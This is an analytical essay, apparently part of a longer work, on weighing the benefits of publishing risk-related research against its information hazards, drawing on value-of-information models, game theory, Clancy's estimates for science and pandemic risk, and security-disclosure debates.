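### Barrett's estimate for global catastrophic risks

When Barrett valued research on asteroids and nuclear war, he first had to choose a unit. Published estimates of what it is worth to prevent a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, so he avoided putting a price on it. He measured how much each dollar lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe, and asked how expensive research could become before research and action together bought risk reduction at no better a rate than action alone. In simplified notation, his equation is:

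V = E[ C₁ × (R₂ ÷ R₁) − C₂ ]

C₁ is the cost of the measure that looks best before the research, and R₁ is how much it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe. C₂ and R₂ are the same quantities for the measure that looks best afterwards. E means the average over everything that might be true, and V is the most the research is worth.

If halving a danger costs the government in the first example $100 million, V is about $82 million. At that price, the government would pay $182 million to remove 1 point, the same rate as $100 million for 0.55 points.

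Barrett illustrated the method with two measures: a 30-year programme to track and redirect asteroids, at $7.5 billion, and a year's food for all of humanity, which he priced at $1.8 trillion by assuming a diet costing about 70 cents per person per day. Tracking worked only against objects that telescopes can easily see. Food also helped against nuclear war and dark comets, which astronomers may not notice until they are approaching Earth. He gave most of the uncertain quantities wide ranges and drew 10,000 random combinations of values.

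| Dangers considered | Fall in yearly risk per $1 billion: tracking | Fall in yearly risk per $1 billion: food | Draws in which the favoured measure was best | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth objects only | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 500 million | 99.9% (tracking) | $400 million |
| Near-Earth objects and nuclear war | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 10 million | 80% (food) | $2 billion |

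Including nuclear war reverses the choice, which supports Barrett's view that researchers should assess such risks together. It also makes the information more valuable, because there is much more doubt about which measure is better.

The $400 million figure is strange, though. Barrett fed the draws into the equation one at a time. If research leaves the best measure unchanged in a given draw, C₁ equals C₂ and R₁ equals R₂, so that draw contributes nothing. The whole $400 million must therefore come from the 0.1% of draws in which food beat tracking. There are about ten of these out of 10,000, and they would have to average some $400 billion each.

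In those ten draws, the funder drops a $7.5 billion programme and spends $1.8 trillion on food instead. Barrett says he ignored budget limits, but in this case they determine what the research is worth. A space agency with a few billion dollars could not buy the food, so the research is worth nothing to that agency.

Barrett also says that research can have positive value even if the best option stays the same. That conflicts with the usual definition, which he gives himself. He could be right if the decision includes how much of a measure to buy, but then the research has changed the decision after all. There is a slip in the derivation too, where he treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. (If a cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of 1 divided by the cost is two thirds, but 1 divided by the average cost is a half.)

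These problems do not invalidate the method. Barrett called his models notional and presented perfect information as an upper limit that real research would not reach. His inputs are also out of date. He assumed that 15% of the large visible asteroids were still undiscovered, and the later figure of about 5% would cut the benefit of tracking by two thirds. If only near-Earth objects are considered, tracking would still be better than food on average.

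Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* similarly defines the benefit of a detection programme as the expected value of learning its results. Newberry estimates this value twice, once assuming that near-Earth objects pose a real risk of extinction and once assuming that the risk is negligible.

### When everyone learns at once

Good's theorem does not cover situations where people react to what others learn, whereas an asteroid does not change course because astronomers have found it. In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) write that it is well known that information always has positive value for one agent but not always in strategic situations.

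Sometimes information hurts the person who receives it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention games in which moving first is an advantage. If two drivers race towards each other and one visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve. She would have done better if she had been unable to see him do it, provided he knew she couldn't see.

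Public information can also harm a whole community even without an adversary. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer assumed perfect markets that cost nothing to use and asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everyone which of several possible futures would come about. His answer, quoted in *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was "NONE".

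If one of two valleys will flood next year and nobody knows which, farmers in both gain from a contract to share their harvests. Once a reliable public forecast names the valley that will flood, farmers in the other have no reason to sign, so the forecast eliminates the insurance without saving any fields. A farmer who learned the forecast privately could still profit by trading on it, but only at the others' expense.

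*social value of homo economicus* objects that this contradicts common sense and experience. The objection holds if the farmers can build a flood bank. *The Two Faces of Information* presents a single model in which public information helps people prepare for shocks but lets them trade less of the risk. If trading protects them better than preparation, information makes society worse off even when it is free and precise.

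Insurance is not much use against human extinction, so this harm matters less here than in finance. It could still affect disasters that spare some countries. For example, governments might agree to pool their food reserves against a volcanic winter when none of them knows which countries would go hungry, but refuse once climate modellers had shown whose harvests would survive.

*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game, devised by Bassan and colleagues, in which information hurts both players. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player guesses its colour aloud, and then the second player guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to contradict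 the first, and each can expect $3. When both have seen it, they both name the true colour and each get $2. Neither can safely ignore what they have seen, because the other would then take the $6.

Public information can also have positive or negative value when two firms compete over how much to produce. *The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2003) derives conditions for each case.

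Bassan and colleagues showed that more information never hurts any player in a game if, once the players have the information, one set of payoffs is the best attainable for all of them at once. In *Positive value of information in games*, they added that this condition is necessary in the sense that without such a shared best, one can construct a game with the same range of payoffs in which some player would be better off if the players knew less.

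Accidents come fairly close to meeting this condition, since nobody involved wants one, but deliberate misuse does not, because no outcome is best for both the defender and the person misusing the information.

### Learning in front of an opponent

The results are clearer for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel confirm that, in a very broad class of these games, extra information cannot hurt the player who gets it as long as the opponent learns nothing new. If both sides learn the same thing, either may end up worse off.

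Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) give a simple example in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* Two players, call them Ann and Bob, each choose heads or tails. The game has two equally likely versions. In the first, Bob pays Ann a dollar only if both choose heads. In the second, he also pays if both choose tails.

If neither Ann nor Bob knows which version they are playing, Ann can expect about 33 cents. If both know, she can expect 25 cents, about 8 less, because Bob never chooses heads in the first version and so never pays in it. If only Ann knows, she chooses heads in the first version and tails in the second. Bob cannot tell the versions apart, so he matches her half the time and she can expect 50 cents, about 17 more than if neither knew.

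People can sometimes infer private knowledge by watching what its owner does. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, considered two firms pricing a new product when the market might be good or bad. The leader sets a price, and the follower sees it before responding. The follower knows whether the leader has paid for a perfect market study, but not what the study found. On Ponssard's payoffs, with good and bad markets equally likely, the leader can expect 3.5 units of profit without the study. It would expect the same profit if the findings were public, so a public study would be worthless to the leader.

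If only the leader sees the findings, the study is worth about 0.55 units. Always setting a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one would reveal the findings and waste that advantage. Ponssard remarks that the leader "knows too much to make it public". The leader should therefore make its price less revealing by setting the low price only eight times in eleven in a good market, and the high price only nine times in eleven in a bad one.

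A defender has the same difficulty. A health ministry that suddenly buys protection against one obscure disease reveals its concern to anyone who reads its contracts. But deliberate vagueness is more harmful to the ministry than to Ponssard's leader, because it would mean sometimes leaving the real weakness unprotected or spending money on decoys.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, doubts that knowledge itself ever causes the harm in such cases. The classic examples compare two different games, one where a player lacks the information and one where she has it. Neyman argues that both situations should be treated as parts of one larger game in which the other players are uncertain too. In that comparison, a player is never worse off if she alone learns more. The driver who could see was worse off because the other driver knew she could see.

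That is somewhat reassuring for a defender who can learn secretly, but less so for anyone considering publication, because everyone knows that a published finding is public.

### Two sites and one guard

A simple game shows how much depends on how quickly the defender responds. One of two sites is weak. The defender can guard one site, and the misuser can attack one. An attack succeeds only if it hits the weak site while that site is unguarded.

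If neither side knows which site is weak, the misuser picks it half the time and the defender leaves it unguarded half the time, so attacks succeed 25% of the time.

Now suppose a researcher publishes which site is weak. The misuser always attacks that site, since the strong one cannot fall even when unguarded. Let *q* be the probability that the defender can respond in time. If she can, the attack fails; otherwise her guard stays where it was, which is the wrong site half the time. Attacks therefore succeed (1 − *q*)/2 of the time, which is below 25% only if *q* is more than one half.

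If the researcher tells only the defender, the misuser still has to guess, and attacks succeed (1 − *q*)/4 of the time. This rate is never higher than when neither side has the information, and for any *q* below 1 it is half the rate under publication.

| Who knows which site is weak | Success rate of attacks | *q* = 20% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
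| Both sides | (1 − *q*)/2 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Only the defender | (1 − *q*)/4 | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Only the misuser | 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The researcher is not a player, but she can choose which row of the table applies. Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir studied such a person in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) and called them a "maven". They worked out which outcomes a maven could bring about just by passing on information, and used that to calculate what the maven's information is worth. A researcher who wanted the fewest successful attacks would tell only the defender, if she could be sure nobody else would find out.

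The threshold is one half because there are two sites. With ten sites, only one of them weak, the misuser's ignorance gives much more protection. The misuser finds the weak site one time in ten and the defender leaves it unguarded nine times in ten, so attacks succeed 9% of the time. After publication they succeed (1 − *q*) × 90% of the time, so publishing helps only if the defender responds in time more than 90% of the time. With *n* sites, *q* has to exceed 1 − 1/*n*, so the harder a weakness is to guess, the more likely the defender must be to respond in time for publication to help.

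Publication may also attract people who would never have thought of attacking. If it doubles the number of attempts on the two sites, the expected number of successes falls only if *q* exceeds three quarters.

Repeated attacks strengthen the case for publishing. Suppose the defender is too slow to secure the weak site before the first attack after publication, but can then secure it for good. The first attack has a 50% chance of success, and later attacks all fail. If nobody ever learns which site is weak, and both sides guess afresh each time, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 44% after two attacks and 58% after three. On these assumptions, a defender who expects three or more attacks should prefer publication, even if she can't secure the site before the first. This holds even if a single successful attack would leave no survivors, because the comparison is based on the chance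 of at least one success.

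## Weighing the benefit of a disclosure against its hazard

In the two-site game, an attack on the weak site always succeeded if nobody was guarding it. People who try to misuse real findings often fail, and even a successful attack would usually fall far short of ending humanity. Anyone deciding whether to publish a finding has to allow for both.

Turchin wrote the value of a public statement as:

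V = ΔI − ΔIH

The info-benefit, ΔI, is how much a disclosure raises humanity's chance of survival through better preparation. The info-hazard, ΔIH, is how much it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe because bad actors learn something from it.

Taken literally, the formula leaves out accidents, because Turchin's ΔIH counts only bad actors. A well-meaning but careless laboratory might read about a risky experiment and repeat it. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is wide enough to include such accidents, so it makes sense to add them to ΔIH.

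### Breaking the terms into factors

Few people could say straight off whether a report lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. It is easier to estimate the steps separately and multiply:

- ΔI = baseline risk × chance of reaching defenders × chance that they act × share of the risk they remove
- ΔIH = chance that a misuser learns something new × chance that the misuser succeeds × chance that success causes an existential catastrophe

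Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask how much of what a misuser needs is in the publication, to judge whether the misuse could succeed. Occasionally the publication contains everything, but often a reader would still need a lot of money and expertise. Like Turchin, they also take into account that defensive knowledge can help an attacker.

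Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous if many others are missing, and the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous. Information may also be especially dangerous if it makes up for something misusers lack, such as money or skill. These judgements can go out of date, because a technique that is too expensive today may soon be cheap.

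### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a researcher is considering publishing a report on it. The report has a 20% chance of reaching defenders who could use it. If it reaches them, there is a 25% chance that they act, and their action would remove 20% of the risk. The benefit, measured as the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, is 1% × 20% × 25% × 20%, or 1 in 10,000.

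There is also a 2% chance that a misuser learns something new from the report. That misuser would have a 1% chance of success, and a success would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The hazard is 2% × 1% × 10%, or 2 in 100,000. The benefit is five times as large, so the report is worth publishing.

If the misuser's chance of success were 5% instead of 1%, the hazard would also be 1 in 10,000 and the report would be worth nothing. Above 5%, publishing it would do more harm than good. The other factors have break-even points too:

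| Factor | Estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1% | 0.2% |
| Report reaches defenders | 20% | 4% |
| Defenders act | 25% | 5% |
| Share of risk removed | 20% | 4% |
| A misuser learns something new | 2% | 10% |
| The misuser succeeds | 1% | 5% |
| Success is existential | 10% | 50% |

A fivefold error in any one estimate would change the answer, and so could smaller errors in two of them. If the chance of informing a misuser were 4% and the chance of success 3%, the hazard would be 12 in 100,000, more than the benefit. Errors of this size are hard to avoid, because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for something that has never happened.

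The baseline risk affects the benefit of a disclosure but not its hazard. Defenders can remove only danger that already exists, while a report might inspire someone who would never otherwise have tried to cause harm. Warnings about very small dangers are therefore the hardest to justify.

The hazard depends partly on the benefit, because a misuser is less likely to succeed if defenders have acted on the report. In this example, that lowers the hazard by only about 1%, because defenders have a 5% chance of both receiving the report and acting on it, and acting would remove only a fifth of the risk. The reduction would be much larger for a finding that led quickly to a complete fix.

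### Information that would emerge anyway

So far the example has assumed that nobody would otherwise learn what is in the report. If others would soon discover it, publishing only brings its effects forward, and both the benefit and the hazard shrink. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning to releasing AI models. Publication makes less difference to attackers or defenders who would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway.

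Suppose that the benefit and hazard in the example build up evenly over a century. Each year that defenders have the information then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million, and each year that misusers have it raises the risk by 1 in 5 million. If everyone would have found out in ten years anyway, publishing now lowers the risk by a net 8 in a million, which is a tenth of the original figure but still enough to make publishing worthwhile.

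The answer can change if defenders and misusers would have learned of the danger at different times. If defenders would have learned of it in two years and misusers in ten, publishing informs defenders two years early and misusers ten years early. The benefit and the hazard are then both 2 in a million, so they cancel out. If misusers already have the information, publishing it gives them nothing and all of the benefit remains.

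Defenders also need time to prepare. Suppose they need three years, and misusers would find the weakness on their own in five. If the researcher tells only the defenders, they will be ready two years before anyone can attack. If she publishes immediately, they will be vulnerable for three years. If she says nothing and the defenders find out only when the misusers do, they will be vulnerable for three years, starting five years from now. Publishing is better than silence in that case only if the danger would be worse later.

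Misusers differ in what they could discover for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication helps misusers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. A state weapons programme may not need the paper, and most lone criminals could not use it. Lewis and colleagues similarly conclude that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, researchers can share easily discovered information fairly freely, because the misusers probably have it already. If there are many unskilled misusers, publicising even an easy insight may be risky, since a lot of them would never have had it otherwise.

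Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this possibility when deciding whether to publish, and instead ask what they would want everyone in the field to do. If five laboratories have the same dangerous result and each publishes because it expects the others to, the result becomes public even though all five might have agreed to keep it quiet.

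Their rule seems too strict when another paper is about to appear. Silence would then protect people for a few days at most, and a researcher who publishes first can explain how to reduce the danger. The possibility that a rival might publish in the next few years is a much weaker reason to disclose, because defenders may need that time.

### Options other than silence

Turchin's formula compares a statement with saying nothing, so silence always scores zero, even though it leaves the original 1% risk in place. A positive score means that publication is better than silence, but another way of releasing the information might score higher. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the whole range of options. For instance, a researcher could publish the main result without the details, or put extra work into defensive tools and release those.

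Suppose the researcher in the example tells only a health ministry. The ministry might not pass the report on to everyone who could use it, so the chance of reaching the right defenders falls from 20% to 15%. The chance of informing a misuser falls proportionally much further, from 2% to 0.1%. The values below are reductions in risk per 100,000.

| Misuser's chance of success | Publish | Tell only the ministry | Say nothing |
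|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 6.5 | 0 |

If the misuser has a 1% chance of success, publishing is slightly better than telling the ministry because it reaches more defenders. Above about 1.3%, telling the ministry is better. Someone who compared publishing only with silence would still recommend publishing until the chance reached 5%.

### Whether uncertainty favours caution

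Researchers often have very little idea how hazardous a finding is. Lewis and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard is worse than overestimating it.

The arithmetic somewhat supports them. Suppose the misuser in the example probably has only a 0.5% chance of success, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the task is much easier than it looks and the true figure is 60%. The average is then about 6.5%, which is past the break-even point. A researcher who relied on the most likely figure would mistakenly publish the report.

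Lewis and colleagues cite Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who studied very low estimates of catastrophic risk. If a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

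Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

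The same correction could reverse the decision in the example. If there is a 1% chance that the researcher has badly misjudged the hazard and it is really 1 in 100, the overall hazard rises from 2 to about 12 in 100,000, which is more than the benefit.

But the benefit is also a small number, and she may have misjudged it just as badly. The report might lead someone to a defence she never thought of. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk as raise it, and replied that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any correction will raise it. That is a good answer for a particle collider, since physicists can avoid any danger from it by leaving it switched off. It doesn't settle whether to disclose information, because the same reasoning raises the benefit as well as the hazard, and staying silent is also dangerous.

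A better argument for caution is that the possible benefit is more limited than the possible harm. Defenders in the example can remove at most the existing 1% risk, but the danger a publication could create has no such limit. If people are confident that a danger is small, any large surprise from publishing is likely to be bad. This argument is much weaker when nobody knows how large the danger is, because people may already be exposed to a serious threat without knowing it.

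Publication is also irreversible, while a researcher who waits can still publish later. That is a good reason to wait if she expects to learn something useful in the meantime. But delay can also do lasting harm, as it would have with CFCs.

Lewis and colleagues add that if uncertainty is a reason for caution, information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable. Secrecy can make that information harder to get. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The journal let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known, but without the sequence few other groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked and the toxin was much less dangerous than feared.

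Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible outcome in that case was a new terror weapon, not a global catastrophe. The argument for secrecy would be stronger for something that could spread around the world.

Staying silent is also a decision, so declining to estimate the probabilities does not avoid the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares the risks of AI with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, makes the general point that people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is just one of the options. It also considers the objection that if tiny probabilities count, a sufficiently terrible prediction could be used to rule out almost anything. The paper sets this objection aside for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Many supposed information hazards are much less likely to cause a disaster, so the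 objection is stronger against a rule of staying silent whenever one is unsure.

### Clancy's estimate for a year of science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) uses forecasts to weigh benefits against hazards. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assessed science as a whole rather than a single disclosure, asking whether people would be better off if all science stopped for a year.

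A pause in science would delay improvements in income and health, but also new dangers. Clancy assumed that in about 15 years, small groups would become able to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He called the period after that the "time of perils", and assumed that each year of science brings it a year closer.

He introduced the calculation with a parent who can delay the time of perils by one year. Let *U* be the value of a whole life and *d* the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. An additional year of danger costs the parent's child and future grandchild 2*dU* between them. New science takes a long time to improve people's lives, so only the grandchild benefits. Clancy estimated that a year of science improves the grandchild's life by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The costs and benefits are equal when:

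2*dU* = (0.125% + 0.261%) × *U*

This gives a break-even value for *d* of about 0.2% a year.

His full model covers the whole world population. It assumes that science takes 74 years to benefit the average person: 20 years to turn into technology and another 54 to spread worldwide. It also gives less weight to the distant future because it assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends are no longer a guide. In the version with more realistic health forecasts, the break-even value for *d* is 0.13%.

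Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate the actual danger. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting near-term events, and the rest were experts on particular risks. They exchanged arguments before giving their final forecasts. The participants did not forecast *d* directly, so he derived it from their answers about the chance of engineered pandemics of different sizes.

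| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of dying (*d*) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Good done by $1 spent on science, compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year | 68 times | 48 times |
| Added yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Break-even value of the long-run future, in years of present world welfare | 18,967 | 95 |

If extinction is left out, science is clearly worth continuing. The experts' figure for *d* is equivalent to an extra pandemic every two and a half years, each as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021, the first full year of vaccination. That is still less than a third of the break-even value. Without a time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good as the cash gift, so the danger hardly matters on the superforecasters' figures.

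#### Adding extinction

The result depends much more on how much the long-run future is worth. On the experts' figures, the net gain from a year of science equals about eight days of the welfare of everyone now alive. The additional year of danger carries a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction. The risk of losing the future therefore outweighs the gain if that future is worth more than about 95 years of present world welfare (4,375 times eight days). Many people would value it at far more than that.

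Under the superforecasters' estimates, a pause is the better choice only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare. With Clancy's simpler health model, the threshold is 472 years under the experts' estimates and about 91,000 years under the superforecasters'.

The conclusion also depends on whether the discoveries needed for the time of perils have already been made. If they have, pausing science would not delay that period, and science would be beneficial at any level of danger. Exactly when the danger begins makes little difference. In the simpler model, even an immediate start reduces the value of science by only about 5% on the experts' figures.

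Faster science might also make the time of perils less dangerous. In the model, that period lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to people's exposure. To offset this, the extra science would have to reduce the yearly extinction risk by about 2%. Clancy estimated that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%. If its effect on extinction risk were similar, faster science would increase the total risk. Under maxipok alone, a pause would then be the better choice in the model with either group's forecasts, because gains in income and health would be given no weight.

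Clancy thought science might do better than this in an emergency. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to COVID-19, and a survivable engineered pandemic could prompt a similar response. The experts in the tournament expected the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from about 0.41% to 0.13%, assuming no other upheaval changed the world first. If faster science brought forward both the danger and this decline, it could shorten the time of perils.

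#### Which forecasts to believe

Clancy gave the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth, partly because the participants best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Another reason was that participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher estimates for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggested to him that some people are simply pessimistic. He also checked earlier expert forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their midpoints implied 2.75 attacks and their lower bounds 1.23, while he counted one.

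This evidence is rather weak. People who are good at predicting opinions can still be wrong about pandemics, and there could easily have been two attacks instead of one by chance. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part in the tournament. All the forecasts are also several years old, and Clancy himself expected advances in AI to make biological weapons easier to develop.

He then gave even odds that science could still affect when the danger begins, and even odds that faster science would not reduce the risk. Multiplying these by the 1 in 4 chance that the experts are right gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He concluded that faster science is very probably good for the world, but acknowledged that the losses in the remaining cases could outweigh the gains. He was reluctant to calculate an overall answer because he distrusted models that go so far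 beyond historical experience.

Clancy's own figures allow a rough version of that calculation. A 6% chance of facing the experts' extinction risk amounts to a risk of about 1 in 70,000 for the additional year. Ignoring any reduction in risk from faster science, a pause would be better if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for a million years could therefore accept Clancy's odds but still reject his conclusion.

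He favors speeding up science in general and separately funding work to reduce its dangers. He makes an exception for unusually risky fields, such as gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities. An average over all of science is a poor guide to a single paper in one of those fields, because most of the benefits in the average come from research unrelated to dangerous pathogens.

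## When publishing helps those who prevent harm more than those who cause it

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system is not safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. Soldiers learn the opposite rule, as in the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when each rule is right.

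He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. That gives four cases:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military |

Programmers who publish their code expect outsiders to fix mistakes that attackers would have found anyway. An army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and learns little in return. Publishing a street map makes little difference to either side. When publishing would help both attackers and defenders a lot, it makes sense to tell only the defenders, as a bank might warn other banks about a new kind of fraud.

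The hardest disputes about existential risk are in the information-sharing case. Swire's model can't show which effect is larger there because, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) points out, Swire rated the effects only as high or low, without numbers.

Swire thought computing differed from warfare mainly because attackers can try again. A covered pit may catch the first raiders to reach a fort, but the survivors will tell the others where it is. Hackers can probe a program thousands of times at almost no cost and learn from each attempt, so hiding a flaw seldom works for long. An attack that could end civilisation is closer to the military case, since it would be expensive to attempt, hard to rehearse, and possibly final if it worked. Repeated attacks strengthened the argument for publication in the game with two sites and one guard, so that argument is weaker if the attacker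 gets few tries.

The security practitioner Dave Aitel (2004) told Swire that he was "simply wrong" to see no necessary difference between computer and physical security. Aitel pointed out that people know if someone has stolen their chair, but they may not know whether someone hacked them today. This gives defenders a reason to prefer publication, because attackers could otherwise use a secret flaw for years without anyone noticing.

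Swire concluded that secrecy suits a military setting, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to act. Publication does more good when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them protect themselves. Biology is somewhere in between, because a health ministry can give orders to its own laboratories but nobody has authority over every laboratory in the world.

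### Information that is already public

Turchin held that discussing public knowledge creates no new hazard, and that a finding adds less hazard the more it resembles published ones. He also suggested that the world may be saturated with hazards, because so much dangerous biology was already online that it would be difficult to make the situation worse.

Gregory Lewis, lead author of the 2018 paper on biotechnology, disagreed strongly in the discussion of Turchin's essay, saying he could not imagine being confident enough of saturation to base a strategy on it. Another commenter, eukaryote, replied that groups trying to make biological weapons have struggled even when they already had a suitable germ, so the world does not seem full of easy routes to catastrophe. If it might become so, open discussion of hazards would hasten this. Someone who is 90% sure of saturation still has to count a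 tenth of the hazard that a publication would create in an unsaturated world.

Saturation would also reduce the benefit of publishing. If a building already has fifty unlocked windows, telling burglars about another hardly helps them, but telling the caretaker hardly helps the residents either, because burglars can still use the other fifty. Eric Rescorla made a similar argument about software in 2004. He found little evidence that programs improved as people discovered flaws in them, and doubted that the benefits of disclosing flaws outweighed the drawbacks. If Turchin was right about saturation, the best information to publish would concern defences that work against many dangers at once, such as better disease surveillance.

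It also matters who has the information. Lewis would judge whether an idea is new from the position of a fairly uninformed misuser. By that standard, someone who finds a dangerous result in the scientific literature and draws attention to it has disclosed something, even though the result was public. Shostack + Friends made a related objection to the open-source view that attackers already know about every flaw. Information about flaws circulates in public, in restricted groups of defenders and in an underground market, and may move slowly between them.

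Turchin added that suppressing information can show misusers that it is important. Lewis and colleagues agree that late attempts at secrecy can backfire. A public row over a paper advertises it, shows misusers which approaches experts fear, and rewards anyone who wants notoriety. This is a good reason to decide whether to publish before the paper is written, but a weak argument against quietly choosing not to write it.

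### Information that misusers could find for themselves

Turchin reasoned that if an amateur has an idea after a day's thought, specialists have probably had it already. He also doubted that someone working from Wikipedia could think of anything powerful that a hostile state's secret service could not.

Lewis replied that many misusers are not secret services, and that a typical criminal or terrorist might miss a fairly simple step but learn it by reading. Eukaryote thought people are bad at judging whether an idea that seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Turchin answered that Lewis's position could look arrogant, because it implies that armchair futurists have thought of dangers that a rogue state's professional scientists have missed. But he said Lewis's comments had made him more cautious.

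They were partly talking about different people. As Lewis and colleagues had noted, easily found information is riskier to share if there are many unskilled misusers than if there are a few sophisticated ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that each of five hostile states has a 90% chance of making a certain discovery unaided, and each of 1,000 unskilled individuals has a 1% chance. Publishing the discovery would inform, on average, 0.5 states and 990 individuals who would not otherwise have known.

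If an informed state has a 1 in 100 chance of using the discovery successfully and an informed individual has a 1 in 100,000 chance, publication adds 0.005 expected successes by states and 0.0099 by individuals. Individuals account for about two thirds of the added hazard, though each is a thousand times less likely to succeed than a state. If each individual's chance were 1 in a million, they would account for only about a sixth. Lewis and colleagues' rule therefore also depends on how much skill it takes to use the information once someone has it.

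Shevlane and Dafoe describe two extremes. In what they call the Einstein case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so publication helps even very capable misusers. In the "script kiddie" case, named after hackers who run other people's programs, the information is so easy to use that publication helps people with almost no skill.

One publication can contain both information that helps prevent harm and information that helps cause it. In AI research, a new insight mostly helps skilled groups that could not have found it themselves, while the code is more useful to less skilled groups. The trained model helps people who could not afford to train their own. Researchers can therefore reduce the hazard by leaving out the parts that likely misusers would need most.

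Defenders may not need the paper either. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a large technology company with its own AI researchers may well have made the discovery independently.

### Whether misusers lack knowledge or skill

Some skills are hard to learn from a publication because they depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, often alongside someone experienced, and cannot easily write down. For example, a beginner can follow a bread recipe exactly and still get the dough wrong.

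Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit knowledge and good management mattered more to past biological weapons programmes than access to materials or written instructions. She drew on interviews with scientists who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. Skills did not transfer easily even between Soviet institutes that had good reason to cooperate. She also studied Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Secrecy made the work harder by separating people who needed to learn from one another.

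If she is right, most publications help misusers less than they seem to. But her evidence comes from past programmes that investigators discovered. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that as laboratory technology improves, applied skill matters less and lack of knowledge is increasingly the obstacle.

Skill also matters less if someone else has already done the difficult part. Crawford and colleagues mention a rabbit disease that began to spread in New Zealand in 1997, after the government refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believe farmers smuggled it in and released it.

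A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no experience attempted a series of biology tasks, some with the internet and AI models and the rest with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

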